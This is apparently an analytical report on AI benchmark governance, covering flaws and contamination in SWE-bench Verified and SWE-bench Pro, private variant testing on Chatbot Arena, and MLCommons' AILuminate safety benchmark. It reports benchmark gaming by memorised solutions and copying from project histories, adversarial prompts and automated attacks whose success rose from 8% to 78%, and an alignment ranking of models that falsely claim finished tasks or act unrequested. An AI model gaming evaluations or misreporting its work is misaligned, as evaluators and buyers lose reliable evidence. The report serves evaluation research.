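Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic listed SWE-bench Verified scores beside their other headline results, and that the trade press treated the scores as proof that a model was ready for business use. In a survey of 100 chief information officers, external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the model. The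 survey suggests that real directors were at least looking at such figures. Companies reported the score because of commercial pressure, not a legal requirement.

Companies did not all produce their SWE-bench Verified scores in the same way. A model needs a scaffold, the software that lets it open files and run commands, and a poor scaffold can greatly lower its score. On a 300-task version of SWE-bench, the older model GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one.

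Some companies also left out tasks that wouldn't run on their machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic later ran all 500. These omissions probably had little effect on scores. Epoch leaves out 16 tasks, and calculated that omitting them would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the maintainers' leaderboard by a tenth of a point.

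### Faulty tests

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers stop too. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the report didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a program that finds mistakes in Python code, require a function named `get_annotation`, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26, the tests checked for work beyond what the report described. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but its tests cover three, because the original programmer fixed all three in one patch. The other seven had assorted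 problems.

Three checkers had passed each of these tasks in 2024. The later reviewers had the advantage of knowing which tasks a strong model kept failing, and the earlier ones were often new to the software. Even so, a process that OpenAI had called "likely to be overzealous" had let through at least 82 bad tasks out of 500.

Those 82 tasks are 16% of the test, whereas Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. Fable 5 scored 95.0%, failing about 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have guessed unstated requirements or memorized them in training, or OpenAI may have been too harsh on many of the tasks. Only the last explanation would reassure a buyer. On Epoch's estimate, a perfect model would score 90% to 95%, so Fable 5's score would need little explanation.

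### Remembered answers

OpenAI's other objection was contamination. The tasks and their solutions came from public websites, and OpenAI had warned at the launch that models had probably seen some of them. To check, it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solution to each task and 15 turns to try to elicit it from the other model.

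Gemini was given only the ID of the Django username task and reproduced the report, the faulty pattern and the fix, including the line numbers. Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from an astronomy library word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for another Django task.

A questioner who knows the answer can easily give it away, so OpenAI had another model look for leaks, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. These examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the test. But OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks that each model could recite, so its evidence doesn't show how much memorization raised their scores. The effect could be large. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two older coding benchmarks by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the questions most like their training data and those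 least like it.

One of OpenAI's examples is harder to judge. The tests for another Django task require an option called `edit_only`, which the report doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1, and predicted that the hidden tests would check for new behaviour. It wasn't reproducing a patch, and an experienced Django programmer today might also know about the option. But a programmer with only the report and the old code could not have known what the option would later be called.

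### The recommended successor

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. In OpenAI's contamination probe, no model had reproduced a complete solution from it. But SWE-bench Pro's tasks also came from the histories of software projects, and it turned out to have many of the same faults.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes OpenAI's recommendation as made the day before. There, a user who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable and said that the maintainers had not answered a report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Epoch had guarded against this in its version of SWE-bench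 Verified by deleting the part of each project's history that came after the issue report.

OpenAI came to a similar view in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 to be broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the test was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

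The engineers also found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests weak enough for an incomplete patch to pass. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified would mostly have missed such faults because it looked only at tasks that a model often failed. The audit may therefore have given the one-sided impression that errors in the benchmark only lower scores.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro were also approaching the maximum. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified had taken eighteen months to rise from 33.2% to 80.9%.

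### Who stopped reporting the score

OpenAI left the old score out when it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Anthropic did not follow at once. In its release of Claude Opus 4.7, it reported in a footnote that its checks for memorisation had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified and two related tests, but it went on giving the scores. It still listed SWE-bench Verified in the documentation for Fable 5 in June, although The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* picked out results on other coding tests. The table gives some of the tests that appeared in 2026 releases:

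| Date | Model | Developer | Coding tests included |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | SWE-bench Pro, Expert-SWE |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierCode |
| September | SWE-2 | Cognition | FrontierCode 1.1, DeepSWE 1.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | FrontierCode 2.0, FrontierSWE v2 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* used yet another pair of tests, Frontier-Bench and CursorBench, to present the model's coding ability. By November, when Franzen (2026) reviewed the company's launch comparison in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, the coding results that stood out came from newer tests. So Anthropic took more than three months to stop relying on the old score, and less than nine to move its coding headlines to other tests. It is less clear when Google, xAI and the Chinese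 developers stopped reporting the old score, or whether all of them had by the end of the year.

The old test's maintainers still listed it on their website after OpenAI stopped using it, and the SWE-bench page about it still offered it for "reliable evaluation". Epoch also kept publishing results, under the label "Flawed".

No single test replaced SWE-bench Verified. FrontierCode came closest among these releases. It tests whether a patch is good enough for a real project to accept, which is a more useful measure than its predecessor's. But it belongs to Cognition, which sells its own coding models. Cognition reported in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) that its new model came within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode at a much lower cost. OpenAI's Expert-SWE is also private, and OpenAI published no results on it for other developers' models. Ganhotra objects that outsiders can't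 check such numbers.

Cognition's own results show why developers couldn't stay with an old test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, its model scored 92.8% and Fable 5.1 scored 91.4%. On version 4, Cognition's model scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. A buyer who had seen only the older version's scores would have thought the two models were about equal.

### What it cost to leave

The most obvious loss was the comparison with earlier models. Restoring it means running those models on the new test, but their developers may already have withdrawn them.

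Running the models again is cheap for a large developer. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts the average cost per task, on Artificial Analysis' own set of coding tasks, at $6.86 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and $15.47 for Claude Fable 5.2. At those prices, a 500-task test would cost about $3,400 to $7,700 per model, or less than $80,000 for ten models. This is only a rough guide, since the tasks differ.

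Switching benchmarks also requires rebuilding the test software, although users who stay with a benchmark may have to do this too. In February 2026 Epoch replaced its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, changed the computing environments and limits, and reran the most important models. Their scores improved significantly. Epoch's main chart now leaves out results from before the change, even though Epoch kept the same benchmark.

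The effect of customers' habits is harder to measure. A buyer used to thinking of 80% as excellent won't know how to judge Fable 5.2's 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Developers can ease the change by reporting scores on both the old and new tests for a while, as Anthropic did in June. Reporting both also let Anthropic avoid the problem in Farrell and Saloner's model, where a firm that switches alone loses out.

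All this is small compared with the cost of changing a screw thread. A Victorian engineering firm had to buy new taps and dies and keep the old ones for repairs, whereas nobody needs an old benchmark to keep an old AI model running. Most of the work on a benchmark comes before it is adopted. William Sellers could design a new thread and present it in a single paper, and the cost fell on the workshops that adopted it. For SWE-bench Verified, checkers made about 5,100 separate reviews before anyone used the test. At half an hour each, that would be more than a year's work for one person, and the test still had serious faults. Developers could easily leave a bad benchmark, but they had trouble finding a good replacement.

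### Who could retire it

No standards body had approved SWE-bench Verified, so none could withdraw it. OpenAI had helped create the test and could speak with some authority about its faults, but it could end only its own use of the test. The maintainers could have taken it off their website but didn't. Even if they had, anyone with a copy could have kept running it.

OpenAI was also competing on the tests it judged. In R&D World's June figures for SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI when it turned against that test in July, and Sina's *Double Standards?!* (2026) reported that Chinese internet users accused OpenAI of changing the exam because it couldn't bear to lose. Other people had found similar faults months earlier, and Artificial Analysis, which has no competing model, had already dropped the test, though the timing of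 OpenAI's decision does look convenient. OpenAI's interest is a good reason to want outside checks on its audits, and in this case they largely supported it.

A committee that included OpenAI's rivals would have been less open to the accusation, though probably slower. It might also have tried to repair the test. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. OpenAI released all its checkers' ratings in 2024, but it did not publish a task-by-task list of faults from either 2026 audit. With that list, the maintainers could have deleted the 82 bad tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and any company that had kept its detailed results could have rescored its old models on the remaining 418 without running them again. The contamination would have remained, because correcting a test does not undo a model's earlier exposure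 to it.

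## Chatbot Arena: a widely used ranking under private control

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types in any question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Because the questions change every day, the test should be harder to memorise than a fixed one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in May 2023. Within two years, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described it as the de facto standard for comparing generative AI models. Baack and colleagues used its ranking to help choose the 11 developers they studied.

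A company now owns Chatbot Arena. It decides which models are compared, how often, and how much of the voting record others can see.

### From votes to scores

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because some models face weaker opponents than others. Arena instead fits the votes to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each AI model i a positive strength π_i, and the probability that i beats j is

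P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A program finds the strengths that best explain all the votes together. It is usual to convert these to points on a scale borrowed from chess, where a model that leads by D points should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, excluding ties, because 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.64. With a 10-point lead, it should win only 51.4%.

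The method can also compare models that were never matched against each other. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This works only if the mix of questions stays about the same. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at other languages but was retired early would keep a score that was too low.

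### A research project becomes a business

LMSYS, the research group that ran the site with a Berkeley laboratory, promised in its early rules to involve users in any changes (LMSYS, 2024). It published all the software so that anyone could run a copy, and it accepted only gifts with "no strings attached". In September 2024 the project moved to its own website, lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented the move as a way to give the project more independence.

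The organisers formed a company in April 2025, according to the research firm Sacra. As McKay, in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, reports, its legal name was Arena Intelligence Inc. and its brand was LMArena. It shortened the brand to Arena in January 2026. Bort (2026), in *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*, covers the first two rounds of investment, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) covers the third:

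| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | No paid product yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

The revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service that began in September 2025. AI developers and other businesses pay for detailed analysis of how models perform with the site's users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) explains that these customers pay for what they use, so the income is not guaranteed to recur. By June 2026, Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

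Volunteers supply the votes, and some of the developers in the ranking are also the company's customers. When it launched the service, LMArena promised to evaluate every model by the same method "with no preferential treatment". It has a commercial reason to keep that promise, since a ranking that people suspect of favouritism is worth less to everyone. But the strength of that reason depends on how well outsiders can detect favouritism, and the first serious attempt to look for it took a lot of work.

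### What the 2025 audit found

Eight of the study's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI developer with models in the ranking. They began the work because the site seemed to be showing Cohere's open models to users less often than other companies' models. Singh and colleagues used records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under false names. To count these models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes answer such questions wrongly, so the counts are approximate. The researchers attributed 27 private models to Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. A separate ranking for questions about images had another 16 from Meta. The researchers found no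 private models from universities.

A developer that tests many variants and releases only the one that scores highest gains partly by luck. To show how much luck is involved, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

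Every battle also gives a developer a question from a real person. The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of this material and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all battles. The highest daily figure for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

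These questions are useful to developers because some of them recur. Of the questions users asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with one month's questions therefore has a small part of the next month's test, which is a mild form of contamination.

The researchers then trained three versions of a model, taking none, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. GPT-4o judged each version against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site. The versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. From first to last, the win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. That would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale if people voted as GPT-4o did. The Arena data did not help on the academic exam MMLU, where the score slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%.

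### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena in early April 2025, which puzzled people who had tried it and found it worse than some models ranked below it. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says that Meta had entered a different version from the one they had tried, "optimized for conversationality".

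The organisers released more than 2,000 of its battles and added the public version to the site. They said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. They also said they were updating their rules.

The case is awkward because the customised model's votes were genuine. Surge AI, a competitor of Arena, describes asking the model the time and getting several bulleted options with bold text and emojis. Surge also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Coin tosses would produce disagreement about half the time, so on this evidence the votes are almost no guide to whatever Surge was judging. Surge has an interest in that conclusion, but its examples suggest a plausible explanation: voters often reward an impressive answer without checking the facts. If so, a high score shows that people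 like a model's answers, and a buyer who needs correct answers has to check accuracy some other way.

### The operators' reply

In its response, the company disputed most of the study's main numbers. Some of the disagreement was about categories. The company objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. But the study counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%), and together these make 38.6%, close to the company's 40.9%.

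The operators had a better case on how much luck could raise a score. The study's simulation suggested that private testing could add 50 to 100 points, although its text gives the larger gain for 10 variants and the smaller one for 20. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that the result depended entirely on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ. They estimated a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That is about right for identical models. A score based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually remove that excess.

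Real variants aren't identical, though. The operators replied that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, which is fair as long as the voters want what other users need. If a developer picks the variant with the most appealing style, new voters will probably like the style too, so more votes won't remove its advantage. Willison complained that the operators hadn't addressed this problem in their first response. They had stressed that they published only the released model's score, but a company could still submit dozens of variants and release the one that scored highest.

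The operators also denied having an "unstated policy" on private testing, because their rules had described it since March 2024. Those rules allowed anonymous tests of unreleased models but didn't mention testing many variants at once. The operators said all developers could do this if there was capacity, and promised to say so explicitly in future. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, counting image models, but smaller developers may not have known they could ask.

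On training, they pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the study had not shown a 112% gain on Arena itself. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on this type of question, so the size of the gain on Arena is uncertain. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented at NeurIPS later that year kept the 112% figure in its abstract but removed the companies' names.

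### Which rules changed

The study made five recommendations. The right-hand column gives the position in the rules that Arena published in 2026, the latest of which are in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Only the developer receives them |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No cap except the system's capacity |
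| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and users' experience |
| List every retired model | There is a public list |

The last change answers a serious complaint. The study had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the site's software listed only 47 as retired. The sampling rule has also improved. An earlier version of the LMArena policy gave the ten leading models three times the normal weight. Arena adds that its calculation corrects for unequal sampling. This can keep the scores fair, but models sampled less often still receive fewer questions.

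Arena dealt most directly with the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score at launch, before the model is generally available, must now confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If it turns out to be different, Arena removes it until it can be tested again. A score based on pre-release votes stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. In their reply, the operators had proposed this label only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel.

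These rules deal with substitution and luck, but not with the main criticism, which is that a developer can still test many variants in private, keep the one voters like best and never disclose the others.

### A check the seller doesn't control

Whitworth sold the tools for his thread, but buyers could check a bolt with a gauge or a nut, without his help. An Arena score is much harder to check without help from Arena's operators.

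Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Doing so would expose an arithmetic mistake or an odd weighting of the published votes, but it would not show how many variants a developer had tried, because the released data leaves out the private battles, as Singh and colleagues found.

A buyer could instead collect its own votes. It would need about 50 for the margin of error on a 100-point lead to be no larger than the lead, and about 4,600 for a 10-point lead. The buyer's staff would ask different questions from Arena's visitors, so their votes might be a better guide to which model to buy, but a different result wouldn't prove Arena's ranking wrong.

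Submitting identical models, as Cohere did, comes closer to using a gauge, but only a developer can do it, and it takes up volunteers' time. The nearest equivalent to a gauge would be an independent auditor with access to every vote, including the private ones, but Arena's rules don't provide for one. The auditor could report how many variants each company had tested and how often each variant had appeared, without publishing anyone's questions.

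Starting a rival to Arena is harder than replacing a fixed test such as MMLU. Anyone could copy Arena's software in 2024, but a rival would have to attract its own voters. With a tenth of Arena's votes, its scores would be about three times as uncertain. Arena therefore has a network effect that fixed tests mostly lack.

The pressure to do well on Arena is still commercial, but the company wants a larger role. In its October 2026 funding announcement, it said the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI was safe in actual use, and that it was starting to fill that role. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena had added a ranking for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. The ranking covers whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim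 to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. A government department choosing between these models on safety grounds would have good reason to ask how many private variants each company had tested first, but Arena's rules don't require anyone to answer.

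## MLCommons: from industry benchmarks to international standards

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and researchers that writes AI benchmarks by committee. Its best-known benchmarks are MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models, and AILuminate, which grades chatbots on safety. In late 2025 MLCommons announced that two international standards on AI testing referred to its benchmarks. A formal British committee took a similar step with Whitworth's thread in 1905, but it went much further than the international bodies have so far, by putting Whitworth's dimensions into the standard itself.

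### Members, votes and dues

MLCommons dates from 2020 and grew out of the group that had started MLPerf two years earlier. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe it as a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, the American tax category for trade associations. Its board balances universities, small companies and large ones. It has more than 125 members, whose rights and dues appear in MLCommons' *Get Involved*:

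| Member | Yearly dues | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Company with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | Yes |
| Company with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | Yes |
| University academic | Free | Yes |
| Charity or public body with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | No |
| Charity or public body with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | No |
| Individual, or organisation with under 10 employees | Free | No |

Paying members also owe a joining fee equal to one year's dues. MLCommons announced an increase starting in June 2025, so current prices may be higher.

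The dues burden small firms most. A company with ten employees pays $1,800 per employee, and one with 100,000 pays 90 cents. A large consumer group or government agency pays as much as Google but gets no vote. This matters less for AILuminate because anyone, including non-members, can join the working group that develops it. The group chose the hazards and made other design decisions by consensus, while MLCommons' contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions.

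### MLPerf and its finish line

AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) calls MLPerf the gold standard for measuring the performance of AI systems. MLPerf's training test measures how long a computer takes to train a model to a fixed level of accuracy. In one of the original tests, the model sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Timing started when the computer first accessed the training data and stopped when the model correctly classified 75.9% of a separate set of photographs.

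Without this fixed target, a chipmaker could advertise raw speed. Suppose chip A processes 10,000 photographs a second and chip B processes 8,000. If A gains its speed from less precise arithmetic, the model may need to go through the 1.28 million training photographs 90 times to reach the target, compared with 60 times on B. Training would then take 3.2 hours on A and 2.7 hours on B.

Luck also affects training time, because a model starts from random values. So companies ran the photograph test five times, dropped the fastest and slowest runs, and averaged the other three.

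The permitted changes depend on the division a company enters. In the closed division, companies train the same model in essentially the same way, but they may change the hardware, software and arithmetic precision, and adjust a limited list of settings. In the open division they may use a different model, so a fast time may be due more to clever model design than to a better chip. A companion test, MLPerf Inference, times trained models as they answer requests and requires them to keep nearly all their original accuracy.

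Companies submit their code with their results, and the other entrants inspect it before publication. They can object to anything that breaks the rules, and in the training test they may rerun their own entries with a rival's better settings. MLCommons' *Join Our Community* lists taking part in this review as a benefit of membership. The review uses competition well, since each chipmaker has a strong reason to find faults in the others' entries. Chatbot Arena has no similar check on developers that test many private variants.

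MLPerf also avoids the contamination that spoils many AI benchmarks. The task is to train on the data, so everyone may study it in advance, just as they may study the specification of a screw thread.

### AILuminate's prompts and its judge

A safety benchmark can't be as open. AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark, sends a chatbot prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, and counts how often the chatbot gives a harmful answer. MLCommons released version 1.0 in December 2024 with help from the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean non-profit that develops AI testing tools.

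The prompts cover 12 hazard categories. Five involve physical danger: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass harm. Another five are nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings, so a company may leave them out where they don't apply.

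Each category has 1,000 prompts in the official test and another 1,000 in a practice set. Some prompts are written as if by a naive user who asks outright, and others as if by someone who knows a little about AI safety and offers an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set and supplies the rest on request, but keeps the 12,000 official prompts secret.

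The hidden prompts are not completely secret, because Ghosh and colleagues tested some chatbots through their developers' online services, which meant sending the prompts to the companies being tested. MLCommons has reserve prompts it can swap in, and can compare the results to see whether a developer has trained for the old ones.

People would take too long to read 12,000 answers from every chatbot, so MLCommons uses several language models together to judge whether each answer breaks the rules. To train some of these models, it hired two companies to label sample answers, with three people labelling each answer and the majority deciding. Outsiders can't check the full system because MLCommons keeps secret exactly which models it uses and how it combines their results. It does so because a developer with a copy of the system could use it to block every answer that would be marked down.

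MLCommons also has rules for developers who advertise a grade. The product they sell must have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one tested. They may not train it to refuse whole topics just because the test covers them. If they break the rules, MLCommons can withdraw permission to use its trademark, correct the record publicly or ban the system permanently. These contractual and reputational penalties affect only companies that want to use the grade.

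### Working out a grade

AILuminate grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent. Every grade except Excellent depends on how the chatbot compares with a reference score. To set that score, MLCommons takes the two safest models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses the worse of their two scores.

Suppose those two models give 200 and 240 unsafe answers to the 12,000 prompts. The reference score is then 240, or 2%, and the grades are as follows:

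| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | 0–12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13–120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121–359 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but under 3 times the reference rate | 360–719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

A chatbot with 144 unsafe answers has a rate of 1.2%. Dividing this by the reference rate of 2% gives 0.6, so its grade is Good. If safer small models later reduce the reference rate to 0.7%, the chatbot's ratio rises to 1.7 and its grade drops to Fair, although the chatbot itself has not changed.

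This helps with saturation, since developers have to keep improving to keep their grades, but it is awkward for a buyer who wants to put a grade in a contract. "Good" doesn't correspond to any fixed rate of unsafe answers, and a supplier could fall below it because another developer released a better model.

In MLCommons's first published results, Anthropic's Claude, Google's small Gemma model and Microsoft's Phi earned Very Good. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model earned Good. OLMo, an older research model that MLCommons included to show how hard the test was, earned Poor. No system earned Excellent, which MLCommons had deliberately set beyond the reach of current systems. The choice of systems was partly commercial, because companies that sponsored the work could have theirs included.

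### Where the judge goes wrong

Most of the available criticism of AILuminate comes from the people who built it. Ghosh and colleagues regard the judge as the largest source of error. They designed it to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it often marks safe ones as unsafe. They argue that this affects the grades much less than the raw scores, because the judge makes the same mistakes on the reference models.

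The argument is weaker than it sounds, because such errors don't cancel in a ratio. Suppose the judge flags every unsafe answer but also 1% of the safe ones. A chatbot whose true rate is 0.3% will score about 1.3%, and a reference whose true rate is 1% will score about 2%. The true ratio of 0.3 would earn a grade of Very Good, but the measured ratio of 0.65 earns only Good. False alarms push every chatbot towards the middle grade. With this judge, a flawless chatbot would appear to give 120 unsafe answers, ten times the limit for Excellent.

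The 1% is only an illustration, but Ghosh and colleagues report that the margin of error on a result can span several grades. The grades for single hazards are even less reliable. If the reference gives five unsafe answers to the 1,000 prompts on hate, a chatbot that gives two gets Very Good and a chatbot that gives three gets Good.

### What the test leaves out

AILuminate's treatment of specialised advice has a clear construct validity problem. An answer about medicine, law, money or voting passes if it includes a warning to consult a professional, and the judge doesn't check whether the advice is true. A chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, add a disclaimer and pass, so a high grade wouldn't show a hospital that the chatbot's medical advice is safe.

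The test also uses single questions, so it misses harm that develops over a long conversation. It has no category for bias. It leaves out expert attackers who adapt to a chatbot's replies, which is a large omission. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval improved its attacks automatically, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds.

Version 1.0 was in English and followed American cultural norms. MLCommons added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). By September 2026, MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone* also listed AILuminate projects on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a chatbot's safety rules), AI agents, and images and other media. These address several of the gaps, though not the rule on disclaimers.

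Ghosh and colleagues also mention as a weakness that MLCommons didn't hold a public comment period, in which people outside the working group could have objected before the rules were final. Formal standards bodies routinely invite such comments.

### The move into ISO and IEC documents

ISO and the IEC develop AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42, whose 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. Late in 2025 MLCommons wrote that parts 2 and 3 of the series had advanced to publication and cited its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing.

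ISO/IEC (2025) published part 2, a 34-page overview, in November 2025. Part 3, on verification and validation, began as a separate project that ISO/IEC registered on 10 November 2022, twenty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. National bodies voted on a final draft in the summer of 2025, but ISO/IEC sent it back to the committee on 30 October. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second final draft in February 2026 and was still selling part 3 as a draft that August.

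MLCommons was also helping to write two other documents. One is part 8 of the series, which covers the quality of AI systems that answer written prompts, including their safety. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore* (2026) dates Singapore's proposal of part 8 to 20 April 2026. But the German standards body lists a start date of September 2025 for the ISO/IEC project, so the April proposal was probably a public presentation of work already under way. The other document, ISO/IEC 42003, will explain how to apply ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI.

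The latest available listings from 2026 put the documents at these stages:

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of AI testing | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Second final draft (August) |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality of systems that generate text | In preparation (July) |
| ISO/IEC 42003 | Guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001 | In preparation (May) |

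In July 2026 ISO/IEC also published a 21-page technical report, TR 42106, on whether benchmarks could grade AI quality according to a system's complexity and use. It gives an overview of possible approaches but does not set a benchmark.

### What a citation obliges anyone to do

A citation as an example doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. ISO and IEC documents separate normative material, which contains requirements, from informative material, which only helps the reader. Anyone who claims to follow a document must meet its requirements, including those in other documents that it lists as normative references. Part 2 lists only two normative references, both about testing software in general. The draft of part 3 also lists two, one on AI terminology and one on evaluating quality, and covers benchmarking in an informative annex of two pages at most.

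A company could therefore follow part 2 in full without running MLPerf or AILuminate, or even with a grade of Poor on AILuminate. The citation doesn't certify that a benchmark is valid or oblige MLCommons to maintain its benchmarks, and ISO and the IEC state in part 2 that naming a product is not an endorsement. MLCommons may not be the only organisation cited, since the abbreviations in the draft of part 3 include HELM, a set of language-model tests from Stanford University, and EEMBC, a consortium that tests processors.

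Part 2 is voluntary, and the Estonian standards body links no directive or regulation to it. A buyer could make it binding by contract, but that would require the supplier to follow a testing process, not to achieve a particular score. To require an AILuminate grade, the buyer would have to name AILuminate in the contract, which it could do even if ISO had never mentioned it.

The practical effect is likely to be commercial. A purchasing officer who needs a safety benchmark and doesn't know the field may well pick one that appears in an international standard. Certification companies also have a reason to promote the series. SGS, which sells testing and certification, calls it "groundbreaking" in *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026).

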